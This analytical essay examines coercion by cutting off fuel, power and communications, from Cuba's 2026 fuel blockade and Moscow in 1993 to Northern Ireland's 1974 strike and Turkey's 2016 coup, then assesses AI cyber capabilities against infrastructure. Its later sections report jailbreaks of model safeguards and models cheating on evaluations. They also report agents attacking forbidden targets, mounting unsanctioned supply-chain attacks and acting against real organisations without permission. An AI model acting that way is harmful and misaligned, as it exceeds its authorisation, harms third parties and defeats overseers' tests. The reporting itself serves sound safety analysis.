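A few weeks into the blockade, Washington began letting American companies sell fuel to private businesses in Cuba, though not to the state. The companies had shipped more than 1.6 million barrels by the end of August, worth over $230 million. Cars returned to the streets and the price of petrol halved to about $2.50 a litre. Private firms can't run power stations, so the fuel can supply household generators but not the grid. Cuba's foreign minister, Bruno Rodríguez, said in September that even limited electricity generation needs $100 million of fuel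 every two weeks. By his figure, the fuel shipped by the end of August would have kept the power stations going for less than five weeks.

This arrangement resembles internet whitelisting, since it denies fuel to the state while supplying the people Washington wants to strengthen. Some of the fuel reaches the government anyway, and the arrangement relieves some of the public misery that might have led people to protest. But the United States now sells Cuba nearly all its imported fuel, which gives it a new supply it could cut off.

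#### What Washington wants

The January order is vague about what Cuba must do. Trump may change the order if Cuba takes "significant steps" to address the emergency and aligns itself "sufficiently" with the United States. Officials have since gone further. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has said that nobody can repair Cuba's economy without changing its system of government. At the United Nations in September, Trump said he wanted "fundamental change" in Cuba and predicted that the government would fall, according to Prokerala's *Trump says Rubio in deep talks with Cuba* (2026). In October, Rubio invited Cubans who want change to work with the CIA, according to Euronews' *Rubio calls on Cubans seeking change to partner with CIA* (2026).

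Cuba is a severe case of the assurance dilemma, because its government has been told it will fall whatever it does. Its leaders therefore have little reason to think that a partial concession would end the pressure. Some may also expect prison if they lose power, since American prosecutors indicted Raúl Castro, the former president, in May.

The Cuban government has made small concessions. It held talks, and on 13 March, after contacts with the Vatican, it announced that it would free 51 prisoners. It later released many more, although rights groups still count over 1,300 political prisoners. It also passed 176 economic reforms that give private business more freedom. These were partly meant to appease the Americans, but the government also had its own reason to let private firms try to import fuel and distribute food, because it couldn't do so itself.

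Cuba's government has refused to negotiate over its political system. Russia's ambassador to Havana said on 24 November that contacts with Washington were suspended, according to América TeVé's *Rusia revela que los contactos entre Cuba y Estados Unidos están suspendidos*, though neither government has confirmed it. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Ask Cuba to Free 200+ Prisoners* (2026) also describes the talks as stalled. At the start of December, the government was still in power and the power was still out for most of the day.

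If Washington was hoping for an uprising, the blockade may be making one less likely. Peralta reports that Cubans have less access to the internet and are busy surviving. Lillian Guerra, a historian he interviewed, thinks the policy has strengthened the regime's lesser-known leaders.

Military force is part of the pressure on Cuba too. According to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), the Spanish newspaper ABC reported on 30 November that American planners had studied an air assault by several thousand soldiers. Trump has given no order, and the Pentagon has not confirmed the report. But Trump has said that Cuba will be "next", and the raid on Caracas killed about 80 people, including Cuban soldiers, so the Cuban government has to take the possibility seriously. If it gives way in 2027, both the fuel blockade and the threat of a raid will have contributed.

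### Comparing the results

All four cuts affected whole populations, not just a parliament or cabinet, and in each case the target still had a government that could decide whether to give in.

| Case | Supplies cut, and by whom | Main demand | Forces behind the demand | Length | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia, 1999 | Electricity, fuel and bridges, by NATO bombing | Withdraw from Kosovo and admit a NATO-led force | Large air fleet; possible later invasion | 78 days of bombing; about a month of strikes on the grid | Full withdrawal, on slightly softer terms |
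| Crimea, 2014–2022 | Canal water, by Ukraine | Payment of debts officially; in effect, return of Crimea | None able to retake Crimea | Nearly 8 years | None; Russia seized the canal |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2022–2023 | Road, gas and electricity, by Azerbaijan or people it tolerated | Dissolve the enclave's government and accept Azerbaijani rule | Azerbaijani army around the enclave | About 9 months | Minor steps; the rest came after a one-day offensive |
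| Cuba, 2026 | Imported oil, by the United States through pressure on suppliers | "Fundamental change" | US forces nearby; a recent raid on Venezuela | 11 months so far | Some prisoners freed and economic reforms; no political change |

Serbia best supports the idea that this kind of pressure can work without ground forces. Milosevic withdrew a largely intact army from Kosovo, which Serbs cared about intensely, before NATO could have invaded. But a large air force was killing people as well as cutting their power, and he gave in only after Russia stopped backing him. The case is therefore weak evidence that switching off the same power stations from a control room would have had the same effect.

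Nagorno-Karabakh is the strongest evidence against the idea that cutting off supplies can work without an invasion. The enclave was tiny, had one road out and depended on its enemy for gas and electricity, and the peacekeepers who were supposed to protect it did little. It is hard to imagine better conditions for a blockade, yet nine months of hunger and cold did not make its leaders dissolve their government. A ground assault then forced them to give in within a day, though the shortages may have shortened the fighting. Crimea is a weaker test because the harm was so small compared with what Russia had at stake. Cuba's leaders could still give way, so that case is not settled.

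One of the four cases produced a large concession, but this is too selective a sample to establish a 25 per cent success rate. These cases are well known partly because they dragged on or ended in violence, and they leave out threats that worked without being carried out. The rate also depends on what counts as a case. Mexico stopped sending oil to Cuba because of a tariff threat, with no American soldiers near its ports, and counting that as a separate case would raise the rate to two in five.

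## Can a rival institution be forced to yield by cutting it off?

The cuts in Serbia, Crimea, Nagorno-Karabakh and Cuba all fell on whole populations. A parliament, a cabinet or a broadcaster is a far smaller target. Its members work in a few known buildings, so an opponent can cut off the people who will decide whether to give in, and they will feel the effects themselves.

Unlike a household, an institution also depends on outsiders to carry out its decisions. A parliament can pass a law without electricity, but the law has no effect unless officials hear about it, clerks record it, and ministries, banks and police enforce it. Most of these people also expect to be paid. An opponent who persuades them to ignore parliament can disable it even if its power stays on.

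In other respects an institution is harder to coerce than a town. A few hundred people can live for weeks on tinned food and a generator, and they may have a backup site. They may also have a legal claim to authority that draws supporters to the building. An opponent usually wants a rival institution to disband or hand over power. If the institution concedes, it loses everything it was defending, so B, the benefit of resisting in Pape's formula, is about as large as it can be.

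### Moscow, 1993

President Boris Yeltsin dissolved Russia's parliament on 21 September 1993, after a long struggle over who would run the country. ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, notes that he had no constitutional authority for this and relied instead on a referendum held that April. The German broadcaster DW recounts that parliament voted to remove him and swore in his vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, as president. Both men now claimed the presidency, and the outcome depended on which of them the ministries and the army obeyed.

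More than 600 deputies came to an emergency session in the White House, Russia's parliament building. On 24 September riot police surrounded it, while about 4,000 supporters camped at barricades outside. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that Yeltsin's side cut off the electricity at 10 p.m. The Christian Science Monitor's *Six Defiant Days in the Life Of Russia's `Red Republic'* describes deputies groping along the walls in the dark while the buffet kept serving by candlelight. The deputies had been arguing over whether to sack their speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov, before the lights went out.

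The government also cut off the telephones and water, and police turned back trucks carrying food or kerosene for the building's generators. A few days later the Los Angeles Times judged that Yeltsin had calculated correctly so far, since most Russians seemed indifferent to the lawmakers' plight. But some leaders inside took the army's failure to attack as proof that it supported them, which is the risk Pape sees in gradual pressure.

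The government offered deputies who gave up their seats a year's pay and the chance to keep their Moscow flats, and many left. Such an offer avoids the difficulty of coercing a group, because each deputy can accept it without waiting for the others. The departures also meant that by the end of the month the people in the White House were mostly those least likely to compromise, along with guards and armed volunteers from nationalist and communist groups.

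Those who stayed could still communicate. Rutskoi and others spoke to the crowd from the balcony, and journalists who got into the building carried statements out.

On 29 September Yeltsin gave the deputies until Monday 4 October to leave or face "serious consequences". The Russian Orthodox Church then agreed to mediate. By the evening of 1 October the lights were back on, which The Moscow Times' *My Eyewitness Account of White House Attack* (2013) calls an apparent gesture of concession. The government proposed to lift the blockade if those inside gave up their weapons. Parliament's negotiators had accepted such a deal, but the lawmakers rejected it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Diary of the Standoff*.

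This was a proper coercive offer, with a specific demand and a benefit the government had just shown it could deliver. But it gave no protection against the harm the deputies feared most. Yeltsin meant to close parliament whether or not the building had electricity, and without their weapons the deputies would have had nothing to protect them from arrest.

The blockade ended on Sunday 3 October, when a crowd broke through the police cordon. The *Diary of the Standoff* puts the crowd at about 10,000 people, and The Christian Science Monitor's *The Bloody Battle for Power in Moscow* at 15,000 or more. People inside the White House were euphoric. Armed supporters of parliament stormed the mayor's office and attacked the Ostankino television centre, which would have let them broadcast nationwide, but special forces held it. The next morning Yeltsin sent in troops, and tanks shelled the White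 House from 10 a.m. In an oral history published by the National Security Archive, an American research institute, the defence minister, Pavel Grachev, described giving the order to fire. The Moscow Times' *Black October Revisited (Photo Essay)* (2013) puts the death toll at 187 or more.

During the assault, Rutskoi managed to appeal live on a Moscow radio station for air force pilots to come to parliament's aid, but none did.

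By Pape's standard the blockade failed as coercion, because Yeltsin got his way only by storming the building. But parliament had been unable to govern almost from the start. This suggests that isolation can disable an institution without making it consent, though that needs testing on other cases. Even in Moscow, the blackout may have done little to disable parliament, since the ministries were already ignoring it before the power was cut.

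Yeltsin might have won by waiting if the police had held the cordon. A few technicians could cut off the building's utilities, but keeping out food, fuel and thousands of supporters required a cordon of riot police, and the pressure ended when that cordon broke.

### Northern Ireland, 1974

In Northern Ireland, the people running the power stations used power cuts against a government. Britain had abolished the region's unionist-dominated parliament in March 1972 and wanted a replacement in which both communities shared power, as History Ireland's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike* explains. In January 1974 an executive took office that brought together unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who hoped for a united Ireland. The Sunningdale Agreement behind it also proposed a joint institution with the Republic of Ireland, which many Protestants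 saw as a step towards Irish rule.

The Ulster Workers' Council (UWC) set out to destroy this arrangement. *'We couldn't do a Prague'* (Aveyard, 2015) describes the UWC as an alliance of loyalist trade unionists, paramilitaries and politicians. The council called a general strike after the regional assembly endorsed Sunningdale on 14 May.

Power cuts began at seven the next morning. According to The Irish News, several large factories had closed for lack of electricity by lunchtime, so their workers went home whether or not they supported the strike. *Northern Ireland facing chaos*, a press report from 19 May, said the power workers had been meeting only about half of demand. Output then settled at about 40 per cent of normal, and areas outside Belfast were without power more than half the time.

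Very few workplaces mattered. By 21 May only two power stations were running, and the commerce minister, John Hume, said in a public address that either half of the system could collapse at any moment. Coolkeeragh, near Derry, depended on a single unreliable generating set (Hume 1974). Ballylumford produced most of the remaining electricity and stood in a strongly loyalist area. About 40 per cent of Coolkeeragh's staff, most of them Catholics, were still coming to work. But Hume told his colleagues he had heard that Ballylumford would close completely if Coolkeeragh's staff were allowed to do their jobs, according to executive papers cited in Phoenix's *Debate raged on how to handle strikers*. Ballylumford's workers could therefore limit what Coolkeeragh produced.

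The UWC wanted to spare homes and farms, and offered to keep the stations at 60 per cent of output if the government closed industrial sites. The electricity service couldn't deliver that, because homes, farms and factories shared the same lines. According to Aveyard, accepting the offer would also have undermined the executive and given loyalists a large role in running the economy.

#### Fuel, passes and roadblocks

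Petrol was much easier to ration person by person. The Department of Commerce's internal review, *May 1974 UWC Strike* (July 1974), gives the fullest account. The UWC had influence over the tanker drivers, controlled the roads and could intimidate filling-station staff, so within days it was deciding who got fuel. Anyone who needed an exception had to ask at its headquarters, Hawthornden House.

The UWC's first list of essential users was bizarre. It included farmers but not the makers of animal feed. Doctors could buy petrol, but the ancillary staff who kept the hospitals going could not. People in responsible positions then explained to the UWC how the economy worked, and supplies improved. The review treats this as a political disaster, because each request for petrol made the strikers look more like a government and the executive less like one. Fuel permits also gave people a reason to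 cooperate with the strikers, whom they might otherwise have blamed for the blackouts.

Paramilitaries did much to enforce the strike in its early days. They put up roadblocks, which the security forces at first did not try to remove, and many people stayed at home because they were afraid to defy the strike. The roadblocks became less important after the UWC took control of petrol, because drivers without its approval soon ran out. Loyalists killed 39 civilians during the strike, most of them with bombs in Dublin and Monaghan on 17 May. The strike had real support in Protestant working-class areas, but nobody can say how many people would have joined it without the threat of violence.

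#### Why the army couldn't run the stations

The government's emergency plan for a power strike was for soldiers to do the unskilled and semi-skilled jobs while engineers and middle managers carried on as usual. The army got the troops ready at 48 hours' notice instead of the planned seven days. But when newspapers and broadcasters began discussing the idea, middle managers at Ballylumford and the Belfast stations signed a declaration that they would stop work if soldiers came in.

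At midnight on 22 May, Ballylumford's remaining manual workers walked out. Senior managers struggled even to persuade the technical staff to shut down the machinery slowly enough to avoid damaging it. The heads of the electricity service advised that soldiers directed by senior managers would not be enough, and the lines between the stations and the towns were highly vulnerable to sabotage. When the army later considered training its own people for every vital job, its preliminary view was that this would take at least two years and might still not work.

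Taking over the fuel supply looked more practical. Early on 27 May soldiers occupied a refinery, fuel terminals and 21 filling stations, where civil servants were to serve only essential users. Refinery and terminal workers arrived, found the army in control and left. The civil servants couldn't get through the traffic to the refinery, so the army flew them in, and an unreliable generator delayed the first tankers until late afternoon. A minister who saw the queues ordered the stations to sell £1 worth of petrol to anyone, which ended the plan to ration it. Workers at Belfast's gasworks then stopped producing gas for consumers. By then water and sewage pumping was also in critical difficulty, because many sites had no standby generators.

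Northern Ireland's chief minister, Brian Faulkner, and his unionist colleagues resigned on 28 May after the British government refused to negotiate with the strikers. Their resignations brought down the executive. Britain resumed direct rule, and the UWC called off the strike.

The executive's fall is partly a case of disabling without consent, since the ministers could neither keep the power on nor give orders to the army. But Faulkner's side did give up, unlike the last deputies in Moscow. One difference is that the executive had already lost most of its unionist voters. In the British general election that February, opponents of Sunningdale won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats. *Strategy in the Shadow of Loyalist Power* (Bennett 2023) argues that the conflict had become intractable before the strike. If so, the power cuts brought down a government that might not have lasted anyway.

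Politicians and historians disagree about whether force could have broken the strike. Paddy Devlin, a nationalist politician whom Aveyard quotes, thought the failure to arrest the strikers did more than anything else to make law-abiding people switch sides. The historian Paul Bew doubts that any military strategy could have broken the strike without serious loss of life.

The 1974 strike also suggests that the people who run infrastructure can use it against a government as well as for one. In May 1977, loyalists led by Ian Paisley struck again, demanding a return to majority rule and tougher action against the IRA. This time the workers at Ballylumford power station stayed on the job, and the strike failed. That is consistent with their cooperation having been decisive in 1974, but other things had changed too. The police were quicker to clear roadblocks, and Phoenix's *Determined planning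 to defeat Paisley* describes government papers showing that the military was determined to seize the power stations if necessary. In the same papers, officials attributed the failure mainly to the lack of a single clear objective that all unionists could support.

### Turkey, 2016

On the evening of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Tanks blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus, and soldiers made a presenter on the state broadcaster, TRT, read out a statement that they had taken power. They seized several other newsrooms during the night, according to CPJ's *In Turkey, one journalist killed, several newsrooms seized in attempted coup* (2016). But Turkey had hundreds of television channels, and the plotters did not take control of the phone and internet networks, as The Intercept (2016) reported.

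Erdoğan was on holiday, but a little after midnight he made a video call to the private channel CNN Türk. The presenter held her phone up to the camera while he asked people to take to the streets. Soldiers forced the channel off the air only later, when the coup was already failing. BBC's *Turkey coup* recounts that he also tweeted and sent a text message to phones across the country. Mosques repeated his appeal over their loudspeakers, and *From Coups that Silence Ezan-s to Ezan-s that Silence Coups!* describes how text messages synchronised the mosques nationwide.

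For the first few hours of the coup attempt, Twitter and Facebook were too slow for Erdoğan's supporters to use, because Turkish authorities routinely throttled them in emergencies. At about 1.30 a.m. the government ordered its telecommunications agency to lift the restriction, and friendly mobile companies gave their customers free allowances. *The internet and the recent coup attempt in Turkey* suggests this particularly helped the president's supporters, who were less used than his opponents to getting round blocks with VPNs.

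The plotters may have been unable to cut the networks, or they may not have wanted to, since they were coordinating the coup in a WhatsApp group. Andrew McLaughlin, a former American technology official, told The Japan Times (2016) that military officials are often reluctant to shut down services that they also rely on.

The plotters closed a few channels but failed to silence the president, who needed only one phone and one station that was still broadcasting. A complete blackout might not have saved the coup either. Resistance around Erdoğan's Istanbul home began at roughly 10 p.m., more than two hours before his call, according to phone-signal data that TRT World attributes to *Foreign Affairs*. Crowds in most cities numbered no more than a few thousand. Mosque loudspeakers would still have worked with a generator, and a blackout would have cut off the plotters' own chat group.

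The plotters also failed to arrest the president or the prime minister, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out, and they had little public support. All four parties in parliament rejected the coup. Esen and Gumuscu (2017), in *Turkey*, attribute its failure to the ruling party's resources and control of the media, and to the legitimacy that elections had given it. Thailand's army controlled online information much more carefully in its successful coup of 2014. But the head of the army led that coup, whereas Turkey's plotters were a faction facing a hostile police force, so the Turkish plotters' neglect of the internet can't fully explain why the outcomes differed.

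Cutting off an institution's last channel of communication matters much more if people are ready to act on its appeals. Rutskoi in 1993 and Erdoğan in 2016 both broadcast appeals while soldiers were attacking their side. Erdoğan's brought out crowds because he had a party organisation, a loyal police force and millions of voters to call on.

#### The engineers at Türksat

The plotters did try to stop the other channels from transmitting. Soldiers landed by helicopter at Türksat, the state satellite company, whose site near Ankara transmitted the country's television. Yeni Şafak's *July 15 Coup Attempt Ali Karslı* describes a team of 13 led by a special forces officer. The soldiers brought five civilians, mostly IT specialists, according to Daily Sabah's *FETÖ's engineers who helped pro-coup troops stand trial* (2017). Five more civilians went to TRT and the satellite television provider Digitürk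 in Istanbul, travelling part of the way in a bus that soldiers had hijacked.

The soldiers told Türksat's staff to shut down every channel except TRT. The staff stalled them for an hour, according to Yeni Şafak, and soldiers shot two employees dead. The men the plotters had brought couldn't shut the channels down, partly because ending a satellite broadcast was complicated. At 3.14 a.m. aircraft began bombing the site. Four strikes in five minutes wrecked a building and damaged transmission equipment, but the broadcasts continued. The transport minister, quoted by Türksat (2017), put the cost of repairs at about 7 million liras.

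These accounts come from the government, its own company and newspapers that support it, all of which had reason to portray the staff as heroes. RUSI, a British defence institute, warned soon after the coup that reliable details were scarce and that the government needed people to believe a particular story. But the channels stayed on the air, and bombing the site would have had little point if the soldiers had managed to switch them off.

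In Turkey, as in Northern Ireland, armed men in the control room were therefore not enough. The managers at Ballylumford refused to work under any soldiers their government might send, and the staff at Türksat refused to help soldiers who were trying to overthrow the Turkish government. The Turkish plotters had expected this and brought ten civilians to replace the staff, much as someone might now bring an AI system, but the civilians did not know the equipment as well.

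## What can AI systems now do to attack or run infrastructure?

AI might help both people who attack infrastructure from outside and people who have seized it, but the two groups need different abilities. Outsiders have to break into systems that belong to someone else. The Russian hackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine opened breakers from abroad, but they couldn't stop crews from going out and closing them. People who already control a utility have to keep it running, perhaps without the staff who know it best. The soldiers who seized Türksat held the control room but had nobody who could work it.

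During 2026, AI systems became much better at breaking into computer systems. The best-known attempts to have them run a power grid were in simulations, and in real control rooms they mostly give advice.

### Why cyberattacks have tended to disappoint

Hacking has usually fallen short of the decisive weapon many people expected, and Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) explains why. An attacker wants to act quickly (speed), do a lot of harm (intensity) and decide what happens and to whom (control). Maschmeyer argues that improving one of these tends to reduce the other two.

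Hackers have to use someone else's system without the owner noticing. They need time to learn how it works, and if they hurry they are more likely to make mistakes or give themselves away. Doing more harm usually means getting into more machines, which takes longer and gives the owner more chances to catch the hackers.

Maschmeyer tested the argument on Russian operations in Ukraine. The hackers who cut the power in 2015 had prepared for about 19 months, and the power came back the same evening. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including some in Russia. It caused perhaps $10 billion in damage, but its makers could not control where it spread.

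Control matters more in coercion than in sabotage, and nobody could have offered to call off NotPetya.

Maschmeyer's later essay, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), adds that cyber operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. It replies to Jason Healey's *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), which objects that the theory ignores several key factors. Urgency may not always be a problem, because an attacker can do the slow work years before a crisis. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some communications, energy and water networks for at least five years. But attackers can lose this access whenever a utility replaces a machine or changes its passwords, so they have to keep renewing it.

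AI most obviously lets attackers work faster, since software can do in hours what takes a skilled person days. It might also raise the intensity of attacks, because a team that once had to focus on three companies could run copies of the same program against fifty. It's much less clear that AI gives the attacker more control.

### Tests on simulated networks

The best public evidence on speed comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks with weaknesses for a model to find. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

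The model works alone in each attempt, and AISI allows it to read and write up to 100 million tokens, which are short pieces of words.

AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the oldest model completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network and the newest completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens, which takes money but no expertise, improved results by up to 59 per cent. On the industrial system, even the newest models completed fewer than two of the seven steps on average.

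Results improved sharply that spring. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, was the first to finish the company network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version then became the first to finish the industrial network as well.

| Model | Company network (32 steps) | Industrial control system (7 steps) |
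|---|---|---|
| Best models up to February 2026 | Never finished; best average 16 steps | Never finished; at most 3 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; average 22 steps | Never finished |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Never finished |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Finished 6 of 10 attempts | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent, so the gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview on the company network may be smaller than it appears. The change on the industrial system is more informative, because no model had finished it before.

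The April version had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial equipment. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the same of GPT-5.5. Those failures were therefore weak evidence about whether the models could handle industrial equipment. The May result shows that one of them could, at least in a short chain that AISI had designed to be solvable.

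AISI is cautious about applying these results to real networks. The ranges have no defenders, and the model starts with network access and is not penalised for setting off alarms. These conditions make a success rate of three in ten look better than it would be in practice. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but a real utility might notice the first failure and lock the attacker out.

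In July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may not show that a model has the skill the task was meant to measure.

Even a faultless run would leave out much of what a blackout requires. An attacker who reaches a breaker still has to know which streets it supplies and how the rest of the grid will react when it opens. Utilities differ in their equipment and layouts, which are often poorly documented. The attackers presumably spent some of the 19 months before the 2015 attack learning such things. A model could read stolen diagrams very quickly, but this would help only where up-to-date diagrams existed.

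Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated how dangerous Mythos was, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. The comparison is a fair objection to treating Mythos as unique, but it also means that at least two companies had reached this level within weeks of each other.

#### Models that anyone can download

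A company that keeps its model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and ban users. It loses those options if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone can run a copy and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best published models matched the leading private models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

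If catching up takes four to seven months from April, a model with published weights would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this sort of forecast because such models may not repeat that spring's unusually large jump. It tested Kimi K3, a newer model whose developer planned to publish the weights, and found that it still trailed the leading American models.

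Cost is a minor obstacle. A full attempt on the company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's earlier Opus models, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating means

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

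OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that company experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and told it to break in. The experts supervised for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account in 12 hours.

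Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results don't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's, since the tests may have used different targets and time limits, but both depend heavily on what counts as well protected.

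The rating doesn't show that Astra could black out a city, because none of the cyber tests in the system card used the controls of a power grid or a waterworks. OpenAI lists disruption of industrial control systems among the disasters its safeguards must prevent, which is a reason for concern but isn't a test result.

Still, some of the tested skills would help. Utilities use ordinary browsers and operating systems in their offices and often in their control rooms, and earlier models had failed at those parts of Cooling Tower. Outsiders also rarely have the source code for the software in industrial devices. Another test used 19 programs to set 262 challenges, in which Astra had to work out how the programs behaved without seeing their source code. Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the challenges within four tries. The programs included firmware, the software built into devices, but they were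 all written for private use in the test, so they may be tidier than the software in a twenty-year-old pump controller.

The rating also measures abilities that many attackers don't need, such as breaking into a hardened browser. A small waterworks may have a control panel on the open internet with a weak password, which less capable models and moderately skilled people can already exploit.

OpenAI limits who may use Astra's full cyber abilities. The public version refused 91.5 per cent of test requests that OpenAI had designed to get round its rules, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has safeguards beyond these refusals. But according to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to find a single method that got GPT-5.5 to comply with every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged.

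### When the attacker's own tool misbehaves

Several events in 2026 suggest that AI could make Maschmeyer's control problem worse. In July, OpenAI agents (AI models that act on their own) broke into a third party's systems during a cyber test. OpenAI then built a version of the test with a tempting but forbidden target beside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after that target in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did.

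Although Astra behaved well in another test, AISI reported in September that it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install, so it can spread to victims the attacker never chose.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar case outside a simulation, in which agents under test took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Security staff noticed unusual data leaving AISI's research systems on 28 July. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do, as an attacker probably would.

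A coercer who blacks out one province and promises to stop has to know that its AI agents have stopped too. If one of them has spread into a hospital, or into the grid of a country that isn't involved, the promise is less credible and the coercer may have a new enemy. This is a minor worry for an attacker who wants only to cause damage.

### Attacks on energy and water since 2025

The most serious recent attack outside Ukraine took place in Poland on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, lists the targets as more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The team compares the attack to arson because its only purpose was destruction.

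*Poland's energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the attackers failed to affect the generation or distribution of energy. The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid company but kept producing electricity. The article also reports that analysts saw signs of a group linked to Russia.

In August 2026 the team disclosed that the hackers had also attacked a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) says the hackers shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. Staff responded quickly enough to keep the heat on. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the hackers had got in.

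The Polish case shows some sign of AI use, though not in its most important part. According to press reports, investigators suspected that a language model had written the core of LazyWiper, a program that destroyed files at the manufacturer. Even if they were right, the model can't have saved the attackers much work, because a script that overwrites files is easy to write by hand.

Other recent incidents were cruder. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, Norway, and water flowed out for about four hours before anyone noticed. Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. That August a Polish minister said his country had stopped an attack that could have cut off a large city's water. In October, Canada's cyber agency reported that hackers had changed the water pressure at a local utility, leaving customers with poorer service. Public accounts of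 the Norwegian and Canadian cases pointed to weak passwords or equipment that anyone could reach over the internet, and didn't mention AI.

The power also failed in parts of Caracas during the American raid of January 2026. President Trump hinted that American expertise had cut the power, but officials did not explain how. If hackers caused the blackout, they were helping soldiers who were already on their way.

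Hackers have used AI in real attacks of other kinds. In November 2025 Anthropic said that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, mostly for spying, and that the model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In February 2026 a security company said that a hacker had used Claude to steal data from Mexican public bodies, reportedly including Monterrey's water utility. Stealing a utility's files can help an attacker prepare to stop its pumps, but stopping them would take much more.

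AI use is also hard to detect afterwards. Investigators usually have the attacker's programs and a record of the attack, and a command looks the same whether a person or a model issued it. Anthropic could see what its customers were asking for, but when a model runs on the attacker's own computers, nobody else can see the requests. The lack of documented cases in power systems is therefore only weak evidence that attackers aren't using AI.

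### Letting AI run the system

Many power grid operations are already automatic. Protective relays open circuit breakers within a fraction of a second of a fault. Other equipment adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds to keep the frequency steady, and software works out the cheapest mix of power stations every few minutes. Most of this automation is decades old and follows rules that engineers can write down and test.

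Control rooms use newer AI mainly to advise operators. Britain's grid operator has used machine learning to forecast solar output. In 2025 California's operator announced a trial of software that reads reports of equipment outages, which engineers previously had to search themselves. An operator can still notice a wrong forecast or summary before acting on it.

The best-known research on letting AI make the decisions itself is a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, which the French grid company RTE began in 2019. A computer program runs a simulated grid, decides every five minutes whether to change anything, and loses if customers lose power. A line that stays overloaded disconnects, and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too. The program can order power stations to produce more or less, or change how lines connect inside a substation, which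 costs almost nothing.

A program might do better than a person at changing those connections. A substation with many lines can have thousands of possible arrangements, and human operators mostly use the few they know well. In 2020 one contest added an opponent that cut lines without warning, and another varied the amount of renewable power. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both. Successful programs tended to leave the grid alone while it was well within its limits, and to test a change on a simulator before making it.

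These competitions show that a program can find useful moves that operators would probably miss, but not that it could take over a control room. In the simulations, the sensors gave accurate readings and the breakers worked as commanded, whereas in San Antonio's water system the sensors froze. A program that handles nearly every week well may fail in a week unlike any in its training, which is when people most need it to work.

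The contests also tested a different task from a coercer's, since a program that cut off a district on purpose would have lost. In one respect the coercer's task is easier, because disconnecting customers relieves overloaded lines, and grid companies already have software that does it during shortages. The difficult part is keeping everyone else's power steady and then reconnecting the district safely, as the failed rotation of outages in San Antonio showed.

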